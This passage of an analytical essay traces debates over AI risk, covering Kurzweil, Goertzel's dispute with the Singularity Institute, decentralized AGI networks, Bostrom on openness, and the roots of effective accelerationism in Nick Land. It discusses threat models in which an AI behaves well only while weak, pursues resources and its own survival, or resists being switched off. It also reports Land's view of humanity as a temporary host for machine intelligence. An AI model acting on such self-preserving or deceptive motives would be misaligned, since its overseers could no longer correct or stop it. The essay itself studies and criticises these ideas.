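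Kurzweil admitted that none of this would work against a hostile AI. Merkle's scheme assumes that the machines aren't clever enough to get around it. "Intelligence is inherently impossible to control," Kurzweil wrote, and no purely technical strategy was workable because a greater intelligence would always find a way past a lesser one's precautions. In the questions and answers, he suggested that a more intelligent AI could protect people from a pathological one. When asked what would happen if the protecting AI were unfriendly too, he replied that the more advanced civilisation usually wins.

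In 2005 Kurzweil was more pessimistic on this point than Yudkowsky, who still thought he could design a benevolent machine. Kurzweil found Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI useful for discussion but saw no way for it to provide an absolute assurance. He proposed instead that people foster liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in their own society, and develop AI step by step in an open market, where buyers have to accept each step. AI would then share human values because it would be part of human bodies and institutions. He acknowledged that this was vague.

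The market catches many faults because buyers abandon products that visibly fail them. But buyers can't respond to a fault that stays hidden until the system is very powerful. An AI that behaves well because it is still weak would pass the market's test at each of Kurzweil's small steps. Buyers also have less reason to care about faults that mostly hurt other people.

### What changed by 2024

Nineteen years later, in *The Promise and Peril of AI*, an extract from his book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) wrote about AI safety much as a researcher in the field might. He called for systems aligned with humanity's wellbeing. He warned that people won't be able to follow most of a superintelligence's decisions even if it explains them, just as the best human Go player couldn't entirely grasp the strategy of a far stronger program. He also singled out eliciting latent knowledge as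 a promising line of research, which tries to make an AI report what it knows rather than what it thinks the questioner wants to hear.

In 2005 Kurzweil saw competition mainly as a reason why nobody could safely give technology up. By 2024 he also feared that military powers racing for superintelligence might neglect safety. But he doubted that countries would or should observe a ban on autonomous weapons if their enemies did not. He welcomed the European Union's AI Act and the declaration that 28 countries made at Bletchley Park in 2023. He said early regulation was bound to contain mistakes and should be judged by how fast policymakers learned from them.

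His main answer was again that each step towards superintelligence must pass the test of the market, and that AI will reflect human values because "in an important sense it will be us". He described himself as cautiously optimistic, partly because he had grown up among people who thought nuclear war almost inevitable.

Whether merging with AI protects people depends on whether it happens before AI becomes superintelligent, and Kurzweil's newer forecasts are less reassuring on this than his older ones. According to the summary of Penguin's *The Singularity is Nearer*, AI passes human level by the end of the 2020s and becomes superintelligent during the 2030s, and people can connect their brains directly to it by 2045. Publishers Weekly also quotes Kurzweil as placing the interfaces that vastly expand the brain around 2045. In the extract, he expects the first brain–computer interfaces in the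 2030s and largely nonbiological human thinking by the end of that decade. Even on this faster schedule, superintelligence could arrive before many people have merged with AI. Until then, people would be relying on the market and the alignment research that Kurzweil praises. Merging might not settle the matter either, since Kurzweil himself asks where human decision-making will be if most of a person's thinking takes place in a system that nobody can inspect.

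### What he signed and what he refused

Kurzweil attended the 2017 conference at Asilomar in California that produced a set of principles for beneficial AI, and says he was actively involved in writing them. One principle is that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity, not for one state or organisation.

Kurzweil declined to sign the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month halt, and gave three reasons in *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models* (Kurzweil, 2023). He considered the letter's criterion, that a model be more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, "too vague to be practical". He also argued that those who paused might fall far behind companies or countries that didn't, and that AI had too much to offer medicine, education and renewable energy. He thought more tailored measures could meet the signers' concerns, but he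 didn't name any.

Later that year he did sign the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *social proof of existential risks from agi*, a list of prominent people who take the danger seriously, includes him alongside Geoffrey Hinton and Connor Leahy. Signing one document and refusing the other is consistent with what he wrote in 2005, when he already called the dangers existential and opposed broad restrictions. He also has an interest in the outcome as Principal Researcher and AI Visionary at Google, the job given in the note introducing his *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*. His arguments against relinquishment are much older than that note, so his employer probably doesn't explain them.

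In January 2026, Natasha Vita-More interviewed Kurzweil for a commentary introducing a debate among Extropian veterans. According to Mindplex, he said that people will naturally come to treat AI as conscious, whatever scientists can prove. This prediction could come true even if no machine ever has an experience. Treating AI as conscious fits his hope that humans and machines will form a single civilisation. It could also make that civilisation harder to protect, because people who regard a system as a person may be reluctant to switch it off, even though their sympathy is not evidence about its goals.

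### Acceleration whatever governments do

The safety camp can agree with Kurzweil that superintelligence might cause extinction and that nobody knows how to guarantee it won't. Yudkowsky concluded that it should be banned worldwide. Kurzweil disagrees because he thinks that policy hardly affects the overall pace of technology and that a ban would mostly change who is ahead, which treatments arrive late, and whether careful or careless people do the work.

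Kurzweil's view that campaigns have little effect on the pace of technology also makes him an awkward ally for effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. If he is right, campaigning to speed AI up is about as useful as trying to obstruct it. The useful work, in his view, is to decide what gets built first and to strengthen defences, and he has accepted regulation and limited moratoriums for that purpose.

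Kurzweil's evidence that the pace can't be changed is weak. The wars and depressions of the twentieth century didn't interrupt the growth of computing, but nobody was trying to interrupt it, and armies at war wanted more calculation. Stem cells are a better example, since governments did restrict the research. Kurzweil predicted that scientists would find ways to make the cells they needed without embryos, and in 2006 Shinya Yamanaka reprogrammed mouse skin cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells. Researchers facing a limit on the size of AI models might similarly look for methods that need less computing. But Yamanaka's method avoided the destruction of embryos, which was what the objectors minded, while a way around a ban on superintelligence would still produce what the ban was meant to prevent.

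Kurzweil also supplied evidence against his own claim that AI development would get around a pause. In 2005 he complained that American regulators delayed new health technologies by five to ten years, and that each year's delay in treating heart disease caused a million deaths in the United States. He thought software, which was almost unregulated, had moved faster. If strict rules can hold medicine back by a decade, they could presumably slow AI as well. He could still object that people die waiting for cures, but he would have to weigh those deaths against a risk of extinction that he has publicly acknowledged.

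## AGI builders who rejected doom and chose decentralization

Ben Goertzel agrees with Kurzweil that nobody will halt technological progress, but he has spent most of his career trying to build AGI rather than forecast it. He criticised the Extropians' politics on their own list in 1996 and later chaired Humanity+, the successor to Bostrom and Pearce's association. For a time he was close to Yudkowsky's circle. In 2008 the Singularity Institute and Goertzel's company Novamente provided the first funding for OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, and he took the title of Director of Research at the Institute.

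The Institute later changed its leadership and lost interest in OpenCog, and some of its supporters began telling Goertzel that his project would kill everyone if it succeeded. One wrote that going ahead without being completely sure of safety amounted to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel answered in October 2010 with the essay "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)", which IEET, an emerging technologies think tank, republished.

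### The Scary Idea

Goertzel described the Scary Idea as the claim that anyone who moves towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design is "highly likely" to bring about an involuntary end to the human race. He accepted that AGI, like nanotechnology and biotechnology, could wipe out humanity in the worst case, but he rejected the claim that this was the likely result.

Goertzel also complained that nobody had clearly written the argument down. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had published on the subject without finding it, so he put together a version himself from four premises. The first is that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people. Goertzel found this reasonably plausible, though he wondered whether a sufficiently broad intelligence might come to feel connected to other minds and be reluctant to crush them.

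Goertzel was much more doubtful about the other three premises. One is that human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values could soon change into one with no respect for them. He replied that values have changed throughout history, already take many forms, and look fairly robust. Another is that a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely, meaning that an AGI would improve itself so fast that people could do little to stop it. He thought this very unlikely until some system had obviously shown the intelligence of a very bright human, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual. The third is that a hard takeoff would almost certainly end badly unless it began from a provably friendly design. He had no firm opinion on this, and he expected experiments with early systems to show what the outcome depended on.

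His reply about fragile values partly misses the point, because people who use that premise usually worry less about drift than about the difficulty of specifying values correctly in the first place. A designer who captured nearly everything people care about but left out, say, their dislike of endless repetition might produce a future nobody would want to live in. Human values have also changed only within the limits of human brains, so their history is weak evidence of how far a machine's values could move.

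Goertzel was on firmer ground in saying that a frightening possibility is not the same as a likely outcome. But stopping doesn't require the outcome to be likely. Suppose someone gives even odds to a hard takeoff and, if one happens, even odds to its ending in extinction. The risk is then 25%, which is a long way from "highly likely". It is still the figure below which Bostrom, in 2002, had thought it misguided to put the total risk of existential disaster. (Goertzel listed Bostrom among the futurists who rejected the Scary Idea, although Bostrom had already described a badly programmed superintelligence destroying humanity.)

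Goertzel also doubted that provable safety was possible. A proof about a computer program applies to the real world only if our physics is right, and physicists have revised their theories before. Nobody knows how to turn everyday notions of safety into a precise mathematical goal. He also strongly suspected that any system intelligent enough to matter, running on realistic computing power, would be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might keep its original goals as it rewrote itself, but it needed far too much computation to build.

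Goertzel concluded from this that it was unreasonable to demand a proof. Someone who accepted both the same premise and the Scary Idea would instead conclude that nobody should build AGI at all, which is close to the position Yudkowsky eventually took.

Goertzel's last argument was that delaying AGI could do harm. He suspected that unaided human minds could not manage the technologies they were already creating, and that people's best hope was to build AGIs to help. Parodying the comment about the Holocaust, he said that anyone who avoided creating beneficial AGI because of speculative worries was "killing my grandma".

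### The exchange with Muehlhauser

Luke Muehlhauser, who by then ran the Singularity Institute, took up the argument with Goertzel in 2012. Both were transhumanists who wanted much the same future but disagreed about how to reach it. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) begins by listing what they agreed on, including that involuntary death is bad and that the right technology could prevent it.

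Muehlhauser said that the Scary Idea was a common view at the Institute, but conceded that "a clear, formal argument for it has never been published", at least to his satisfaction. He wished that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written such a paper ten years earlier. He expected Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, to be good. Because the case for doom is now in print, critics today can dispute it but can no longer say that it is unwritten.

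In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Goertzel also described a 2010 argument with Anna Salamon of the Institute, who was giving a guest lecture to his class at Rutgers University. She defended the Scary Idea by saying that a random mind has effectively no chance of being friendly. He objected that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to build one with a friendly-looking goal system and a roughly human-like design, then raise it carefully and make it part of society. She then said that there was still some risk and that, with so much at stake, it was better to be safe. He considered this a platitude and a retreat from her original claim.

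His objection to reasoning about random minds is good, and the doomers' case is stronger without that reasoning. Builders choose among possible minds, but they can choose only by what they observe, and Kurzweil's market test has the same weakness.

Goertzel and Muehlhauser disagreed longest about whether a very intelligent machine could have a very silly goal. Goertzel's example was a machine whose goal is to turn every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. He called this goal stupid and "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser replied that the goal was stupid only by human standards, and that such a machine was unlikely to change it.

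Goertzel's best answer was an engineering argument that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so a real mind probably runs partly on processes that don't serve any stated goal, and its goals may shift as it deals with the world. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, he accepted that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis might be true in principle but said that only practice mattered. He proposed instead an "Interdependency Thesis", according to which different levels of intelligence tend to go with different sorts of goals in the actual world. He thought, for instance, that a superintelligence built to calculate the digits of pi would probably end up doing something less idiotic, though one reader pointed out that some people already happily devote their lives to pi.

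Even if the Interdependency Thesis is true, it helps people only if more intelligent machines tend towards goals that are good for people. A machine might give up making Mickey Mouses for a much more interesting goal that still didn't include us. Goertzel admitted that he had no rigorous argument for his intuition, and added that the Institute had none for its view either.

They also disagreed about whether machines with very different goals would pursue some of the same things, such as computing power, resources and their own survival. Muehlhauser thought they would, because almost any plan goes better with more resources and fails if someone switches the planner off. Goertzel thought the argument worked only if separate AIs competed for resources, as animals do, and he doubted that they would.

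Goertzel came to think that on both sides "the strings of reason are pulled by the puppet-master of intuition". The Institute felt that AGI would kill everyone but could show only that it might, while he felt that a well-raised OpenCog would be benevolent but could show only that this was plausible. He concluded that a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, but that stopping somebody else's takes an ironclad argument or a good deal of hysteria. This is a fair description of democratic societies, and it resembles the burden of proof in More's proactionary principle.

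### Raising a machine

Goertzel proposed teaching a machine values through an upbringing rather than relying on a proof. He argued that people know their values mostly through habit, empathy and remembered experience, and only slightly as statements they could write into a program. A machine would therefore have to learn them as children do, by living among people who correct and encourage it. In 2012 he guessed that programmers had implemented about half of the OpenCog design. He expected the finished system to be "a sort of idiot savant childlike mind" that would need educating about the world and itself.

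This argument relies heavily on the comparison with children. Evolution has prepared children's brains for affection, shame and imitation, and even so a loving upbringing sometimes fails. A machine could learn what its teachers value without coming to value it too, as an anthropologist can learn a village's customs without adopting them. Goertzel would reply that builders can give the machine a roughly human-like design, but that moves much of the work of instilling values from upbringing back to programming.

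Goertzel also proposed that scientists build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, video-game characters and robot maids, and study their ethics along with their intelligence. They would combine theory and experiment to develop a proper science of the subject. Humanity would then decide what to do next. It might build a superhuman AI, pause because of the risks, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people and prevent dangerous technologies from getting out of hand.

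This plan makes him more moderate than the usual picture of an accelerationist, because it could lead to a pause. It depends on a gradual takeoff, since researchers can learn from toddler-level AGIs only if the systems stay at that level long enough to study. It also depends on lessons from weak systems holding for strong ones, which nobody can test in advance.

Muehlhauser was sceptical about the Nanny. He suggested that its builders would probably have to make its goals survive repeated self-modification, a problem the Institute itself had not solved. Goertzel thought they could avoid this problem by making the Nanny somewhat more intelligent than people and not letting it rewrite itself radically.

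Goertzel's preference for working in the open also went back to these years. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) accepted that friendliness probably could not be guaranteed and looked for ways to make it more likely. Goertzel has since gone beyond publishing the code and tried to decentralize the ownership and operation of AI.

### How decentralized AGI is meant to work

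SingularityNET, which Goertzel helped found in 2017 and still leads, is a marketplace for AI programs that uses a blockchain, a shared record of transactions kept by many computers. Developers offer programs for tasks such as translating text or recognising faces, and customers pay for each use in tokens, a kind of digital money issued for the marketplace. Programs can also be customers, so a complicated request might pass through several programs whose owners have never met. Goertzel hopes that a general intelligence will eventually grow out of a network like this, and that no single company will own it.

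SingularityNET and two other blockchain projects formed the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance in March 2024, according to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*. CUDOS, a network for sharing computing power, joined that September.

| Member | What it brought | What happened to its token |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch.ai | Tools for building software agents and a registry where agents can find one another | FET became the shared token, under the name ASI |
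| SingularityNET | AGI research and MeTTa, a programming language for it | Holders could exchange AGIX for FET |
| Ocean Protocol | A system for sharing and selling data | Holders exchanged about 81% of OCEAN before the project left |
| CUDOS | Computing power | The Alliance absorbed its supply |

The merger was loose. Mayer Brown (2024), a law firm, noted that each project would keep its own leadership, staff and treasury and would have no fixed obligation to work with the others. The Alliance was formed to keep superintelligence out of a few hands, but the proposal put its foundation under a small council that would start with four members: Humayun Sheikh of Fetch.ai as chairman, Goertzel as chief executive, and Ocean's co-founders Trent McConaghy and Bruce Pon.

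Ocean left on 9 October 2025 and withdrew its directors with immediate effect, saying it wanted its own funding and control over its token. Superintelligence Alliance, the company behind the project, replied that its board was taking legal advice. In *Beyond the Token Merger*, Hayes reports Ocean's complaint that Fetch.ai had pressed it to convert tokens from a treasury Ocean considered independent. Ocean also called the Alliance's governance slow and focused more on show than on products, a description that Fetch.ai and SingularityNET dispute.

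Hayes writes that the Alliance has built a working set of agent tools, a service for renting graphics chips, and a compact agent program written in MeTTa. The Alliance's blockchain, which will also use MeTTa, was still a test version for developers in July 2026. Fetch.ai has claimed about three million agents, but an outside audit found some 36,000 active ones. The article appears on a site that describes its reporters as "minds" and may be machine-written, so its figures warrant caution. Still, the article as a whole describes a network of useful programs and nothing that looks like AGI.

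The network has a form of governance in which many people take part. It had 91 validators, the computers that check and record transactions, and about 25,000 token holders backed them. But validators check whether payments follow the rules and cannot tell whether the program receiving a payment is safe. Backing is also proportional to tokens held, so people who can afford more tokens can have more influence.

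### Who could stop a faulty system

Decentralization is an answer to the real danger that whoever controls the first superintelligence might be able to impose their wishes on everybody else. People in the safety camp worry about this too. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) wrote that many people are "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create AGI and choose its values, and reported that safety researchers disagreed about how open the field should be. The fear is also widespread among the public. BlockEden.xyz (2026) cites a survey, released with a 2025 presentation on AGI, in which 48% of Americans thought that advanced AI mainly serves a few large companies and governments.

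In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom analyzed the trade-off by separating the control problem, which is how to make an AI do what its designers intend, from the political problem, which is how to get the people who control it to use it for the common good. He argued that openness helps with the political problem by making it less likely that a small group will control the future, but that it probably makes the control problem worse.

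If everybody has the same algorithms, the leading developers will be close together. Suppose one of them finishes an AI and then needs six months to build and test the controls. A developer with a two-year lead can wait and still be first, but one with a two-week lead would lose first place to somebody less careful. The same goes for any safety measure that makes the AI slower. Bostrom added that having more competitors makes it likelier that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. For illustration, suppose each developer independently has a 5% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, with three developers and 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%, with thirty.

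Supporters of decentralization often reply that many AIs would keep one another in check, so no single faulty system could do much harm. Bostrom doubted this. Competition among modern humans did little for the other human species that lived alongside them, and rival AIs might likewise balance one another without protecting us. AIs built from the same open code might also share a flaw and fail together. Goertzel himself had accepted in 2012 that the argument about machines seeking resources and self-preservation applies to a population of separate, competing AIs. A marketplace where programs compete for payment could create such a population.

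Bostrom did think openness had safety advantages. Developers can more easily fool themselves about whether their AI is safe than about whether it is powerful, so outside experts may contribute more to safety than to capability. He thought sharing safety techniques was clearly good, and welcomed openness about a project's goals and plans. He also considered a policy of publishing everything now and stopping when the technology becomes dangerous. But a developer who can stop later has made no binding promise to share, and such a promise was one of the main reasons for openness.

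Goertzel's answer has to be pieced together from his earlier writings, and it assumes gradual progress. If AGI develops over years, people will notice faults in some systems while others can still respond, and nobody will need a single switch that stops everything. He also thinks the race will continue whatever anyone decides, which would make the ability to pause worth little. If a hard takeoff is likely, though, there could be no chance to recover from the first serious fault, and a network without an owner would be a bad place for it to happen.

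Goertzel's earlier plans don't fit easily with decentralization, even on his own assumptions. In 2010 he said he worried much more about "nasty humans" misusing early AGIs than about hard takeoffs, and open code is available to those people too. One reply is that open code also helps people build defences, an idea close to the "defensive accelerationism" of Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Goertzel also wanted humanity to be able to choose a pause or an AGI Nanny after studying the early systems. Either would need power over everybody, which a network designed to have no controller doesn't provide. Ocean's departure is a small example, since a member that can leave the alliance in a day over tokens could leave just as quickly over an agreement to stop.

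Decentralized AI has more points of control than its supporters claim. The Alliance has a registered company and a board that a court could give orders to, and its programs run on physical computers that somebody could unplug. Computing power also limits how far ownership can spread. Bostrom pointed out that when everyone has the algorithms, influence goes to those with the most hardware, mostly governments and people who are already rich. CUDOS helps the Alliance a little with this, but its resources are tiny compared with those of the largest AI companies.

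Goertzel hopes that wider participation will speed up AGI research. In July 2026, The AI Collective (2026), a network that claims more than 250,000 members, announced a partnership with the AGI conference series he founded. He said the partnership could expand AGI research "beyond what has been historically possible". Faster research would leave less time for the careful early experiments he asked for in 2010.

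### Voss and Legg

Not every AGI builder who rejected doom chose decentralization. Peter Voss, who comes from the same circle and helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", also thinks AGI is much more likely to help people than to destroy them. But he has pursued AGI through ordinary private companies, without tokens or shared ownership.

Shane Legg took the danger much more seriously but worked to build AGI anyway. He had worked for one of Goertzel's companies around 2000, and suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" to him. In 2010 he co-founded DeepMind, and the following year he told an interviewer that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century. In 2023 he signed the same one-sentence statement on extinction risk as Kurzweil. His career shows that someone with Extropian connections could want to build AGI without being confident that it would turn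 out well.

Bostrom's analysis gives a builder who fears extinction a reason to want a lead over competitors. All three of DeepMind's founders gave Bostrom comments on his paper about openness. But a lead also frightens other people. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the next year Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI, partly because they didn't want Google to control AGI. Musk said at the time that the best protection against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. OpenAI later stopped publishing its most powerful models, so its founders' attempt to prevent a monopoly mostly produced a second large laboratory and a closer race.

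## Where effective accelerationism came from: Nick Land or the Extropians

The founders of effective accelerationism wanted AGI as much as Goertzel and Legg did, but there is no good evidence that any of them came from the Extropians' circle. When they published their principles in 2022, they cited Nick Land, an English philosopher who had argued in the 1990s that capitalism would produce machine intelligence and leave humanity behind. Evans (2025), in *Accelerationism, AI and Dark MAGA*, calls Land's accelerationism the "British cousin" of Extropianism. Even if Evans is right, this means only that the two share ancestors, not that one descends from the other, so e/acc could have drawn heavily on Land without drawing on Max More at all.

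### Capital as a runaway process

Land taught at the University of Warwick, where he dominated a group of students and artists called the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit. In the spring of 1994 he gave a talk there called "Meltdown". Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), a repost of a New Yorker article, quotes its opening, in which a "technocapital singularity" captures the Earth as trade and technology speed each other up, social order crumbles, and markets learn to manufacture intelligence. The year before, Land had described capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that builds itself from the resources of its enemy, mankind, but few people at the time understood what he meant.

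Land was easier to follow two decades later. *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (Land, 2017) is based on the difference between two kinds of feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback, turning the heating down when a room gets too warm so that the temperature stays about the same. In positive feedback, a change causes more of the same change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound rises to a howl. Land thinks capitalism runs on positive feedback. Commerce pays for industry, industry gives commerce more to sell, and each round is bigger than the last. He thinks this process has no purpose beyond its own growth, and that mankind is "its temporary host, not its master".

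The step from markets to machine intelligence is clearer in *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, a later discussion between Land and Vincent Lê, a philosopher who has written a book about him. Lê argues that competition forces producers to spend most of their profits on better means of production, because those who spend them on themselves fall behind. In his view, better tools start as a means of getting what people want and end up as the goal. Land agreed with much of this. On this account, if machines can do a firm's thinking more cheaply than employees can, the firm has to use them or lose to a rival. Once machines also design the next machines, the process no longer needs people, and Land sees no reason why it should keep them.

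Lê compares this with the argument Muehlhauser and Goertzel debated in 2012, that machines with very different goals will all seek resources and power. But Land applies it to the whole economy, so his version doesn't depend on anyone building a single machine with a dangerous goal.

Positive feedback is real, but it doesn't continue for ever. The howl stops getting louder when the amplifier reaches its limit, and Robin Hanson's objection about diminishing returns suggests that the economy might have limits too. Land doesn't estimate how strong the feedback is, but "Meltdown" contains a series of dates, which Evans reprints: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. The first gap is 256 years, and each later gap is half the one before. If the gaps kept halving, the series would end in 2012. A subscriber to the Extropians' list used the same arithmetic in 1996 to fit infinitely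 many doublings into three years. Land's series has the same weakness, although he may not have meant it as a serious forecast.

In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published a manifesto for a left-wing accelerationism, which would take technological progress from capitalism and use it against capitalism. Land replied that whatever keeps society accelerating is capital by definition, so an anti-capitalist version could never achieve much. This definition makes his thesis hard to test, because even a government laboratory would count as capital if it accelerated society enough.

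### Land and the Extropians compared

Like Land, the Extropians admired markets and expected minds far beyond human ones, but they expected to benefit personally. Evans quotes Land saying that he has "no interest in human liberation" and wants to liberate the means of production instead. Hans Moravec, the prominent Extropian speaker whose views were closest to Land's, was content for machines to take over eventually, but he regarded them as humanity's children, whereas Land described them as an invader.

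The Extropians made Self-Direction one of their principles, whereas Land doubts that people direct very much. Sobchak reports in *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'* that Land said the only agency left is to listen to what is happening and cooperate with it. Land calls this "alignment", a word that safety researchers use for making machines do what people want. He was less absolute when Lê suggested that politics can't take people off the track but can change their speed along it. Land agreed, and compared the problem to Calvinism, in which God has already settled everything and believers still have to act. Recommending acceleration only makes sense if people have some choice of this kind.

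Extropians signed up for cryonics because they wanted to see the future themselves. Land told Sobchak that the idea of a "sealed, internal self" that originates its own thoughts is unsustainable, and that a human being is more like an interface through which outside forces pass. The Extropian Alexander Chislenko had also rejected the idea of a fixed self, but he did so to explain how a person might survive enormous changes. Land isn't trying to help people survive, and the best-known line of his "Meltdown" is "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future."

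When Sobchak asked Land whether he was optimistic, he said optimism and pessimism were emotional categories that didn't apply. The Extropians had made optimism one of their principles. Earlier in the interview, Land had said that acceleration isn't progress but "a kind of entropy with speed attached", which is roughly what the Extropians named themselves against.

Land is therefore closer to Yudkowsky than to More on what superintelligence will do to people if nobody stops it. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop it. Land thinks resisting is mostly futile, and unlike Yudkowsky he doesn't regard the end of humanity as a reason to try.

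### How e/acc began

The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates the introduction of effective accelerationism to a May 2022 tweet, in which a user calling himself Beff Jezos announced it as a direct product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". Several people replied by asking what it was. The name was a pun on effective altruism. In July, Beff Jezos and another pseudonymous user, bayeslord, published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. QOSHE's *The no-human future* (2026), a repost of an essay that Lê wrote for Aeon, credits those two with coining the term, but the Notes refer readers to an "original post" by a third user, Swarthy.

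The Notes begin with a claim from thermodynamics, that the universe favours matter which captures and uses more energy, and present life and intelligence as results of this. They describe companies and states as "meta-organisms" made up of many people, and argue that these compete for resources, which a capitalist economy sends to the ones useful to civilisation. The Notes conclude that capitalism is a form of intelligence, and that people should help it along instead of slowing it down. They aim to bring its end point, "the technocapital singularity", closer.

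Their case against regulation is mostly about knowledge. Planners work with models simple enough for a person to understand, but an economy is too complicated for such models and keeps changing. Information gets worse as it travels up a hierarchy, and a mistake at the top affects everybody below. Their alternative is therefore a market with a lot of variety, which they support with the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that average fitness rises faster in a population whose members differ more in fitness.

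Fisher's theorem applies less well to existential risks than to ordinary products. Selection improves a population because the less fit members leave fewer descendants while the rest carry on. If one bad variant can kill everybody, variety adds to the danger, as Bostrom's argument about the number of competing AI developers suggests. The authors think people shouldn't worry about being overtaken, because higher intelligence has an advantage and will spread. Even if that is true, it doesn't reassure anyone who worries about what will happen to people with less intelligence.

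The Notes contrast the movement with transhumanism in one sentence, which professes "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life. Beff Jezos and some of his co-authors call themselves post-humanists and think that intelligence must move to non-biological materials to spread to the stars.

This is wrong about the Extropians. Their Principles had once included uploading the mind to a computer, and Marvin Minsky expected people to become machines. The Notes get closer to the real difference when they object to keeping the human form as the starting point, which they compare to believing that the sun goes round the Earth. Most Extropians would give up biology only if they themselves survived the change, whereas the Notes value the total amount of intelligence, regardless of who has it.

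In December 2023 Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian quantum computing engineer who had led work on quantum deep learning at Google X and then founded the company Extropic. Lonsdale's *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement* says that Verdon started e/acc as a cultural counterforce to the doomers and to the degrowth movement, which wants rich economies to shrink. By this account, opposing the safety camp was part of e/acc's purpose from the start.

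### The evidence for each ancestry

The founders' known memberships don't support tracing e/acc to either the Extropians or Land. No founder is known to have been on the Extropians' mailing list, but bayeslord and Swarthy are pseudonyms, so searching the archive for those names wouldn't settle whether they were on it. There is also no evidence that any founder studied with Land or belonged to his group at Warwick.

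Giulio Prisco, who calls himself a card-carrying Extropian from the 1990s, is the clearest personal link between the Extropians and e/acc. He wrote in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) that e/acc gave him "similar vibes" and covered everything the Extropian lists used to discuss, and that he was considering adopting the label. He also quoted the sentence about the biological substrate and mostly agreed with it, although it was meant to distinguish e/acc from people like him. Prisco is good evidence that an Extropian can feel at home in e/acc, but he arrived more than a year after the founders had written their principles, so his example can't show where they got them.

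The evidence that effective accelerationism drew on Land is much stronger than the evidence that it drew on the Extropians. A note at the end of the founders' text says that Land also emphasised the idea of capitalism as a form of intelligence, in what they call his "original founding text for accelerationism". The phrase "technocapital singularity" appears in the first sentence of "Meltdown" and is unusual enough that coincidence is unlikely. Dodds, in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, likewise traces the movement's talk of a "technocapital machine" to him. The Notes contain no acknowledgement of the Extropians and none of their distinctive vocabulary. Verdon's choice of the company name Extropic suggests that he may have known the word "extropy", but it doesn't show what he had read or when.

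The founders' debt to Land is still limited. They write that Land "would also" emphasise an idea, wording that could describe someone who agrees with them as well as someone who taught them. They base their main argument on the physicist Jeremy England, whom they cite by name. The Notes also don't mention Land's politics. In the 2010s Land became a leading figure in neoreaction, an online movement that wants to replace democracy with states run like companies, and Evans describes him as convinced that races differ in intelligence. In the Notes, the founders do express admiration for network states, online communities that would compete for members under different forms of government. This idea has something in common with Land's preference for city-states run as businesses, but the founders credit it to the investor Balaji Srinivasan.

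Effective accelerationism is connected to the Extropians indirectly, through its opponents. Effective altruists and the rationalist community took up the AI arguments of Yudkowsky, a former Extropian. The founders of effective accelerationism named their movement after effective altruism and defined it against doomers, so they took the subject of their dispute from people with Extropian roots. The philosopher Émile Torres told Dodds that the two sides were having a "family dispute", because both expect a science-fiction future and want to maximise value. Torres was describing a similarity, however, and taking the subject of an argument from one's opponents is only a weak form of descent.

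The strongest argument for an Extropian origin is that e/acc resembles Extropianism, particularly in the views of its followers. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), by a writer from the older accelerationist scene, recounts a reply from Garry Tan, a well-known Silicon Valley supporter of e/acc. Tan objected that the core of e/acc was technological optimism and that its supporters wanted to create as much human abundance as possible. That view fits Extropian thought but not Land's. In October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto in which the techno-capital machine works for people, and Lê thinks that both Andreessen and the movement have misunderstood Land.

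Some of the likeness comes from common sources. Land told Lê that Friedrich Hayek was his favourite Austrian-school economist because of his feeling for spontaneous order. The Extropians made spontaneous order one of their principles, and Dodds places Verdon and Andreessen in Hayek's tradition. Science fiction is another common source. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) says that e/acc borrows from both Land and science fiction, and that it turns William Gibson's frightening, almost living corporations into a promise. Noys, who gave accelerationism its name as a critic of it, has no reason to make its origins look more impressive. Gibson's novels also influenced Land, so the founders could have got their "meta-organisms" from science fiction directly or through Land.

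Land's influence on the text that founded e/acc is therefore better documented than the Extropians' influence. But many of the people who later put "e/acc" in their profiles believe something closer to Extropianism, whether or not they have heard of it.

### What Land makes of other accelerationists

Land's most relevant comment on allies was about some American communists who want to speed up capitalism so that machines will make human labour unnecessary. If they recommend acceleration, he told Lê, "then I'm your brother", and it didn't matter to him that they expected it to lead somewhere different. By that standard he should also welcome e/acc, including the supporters who think the machines will serve them, but that wouldn't mean he thinks they are right.

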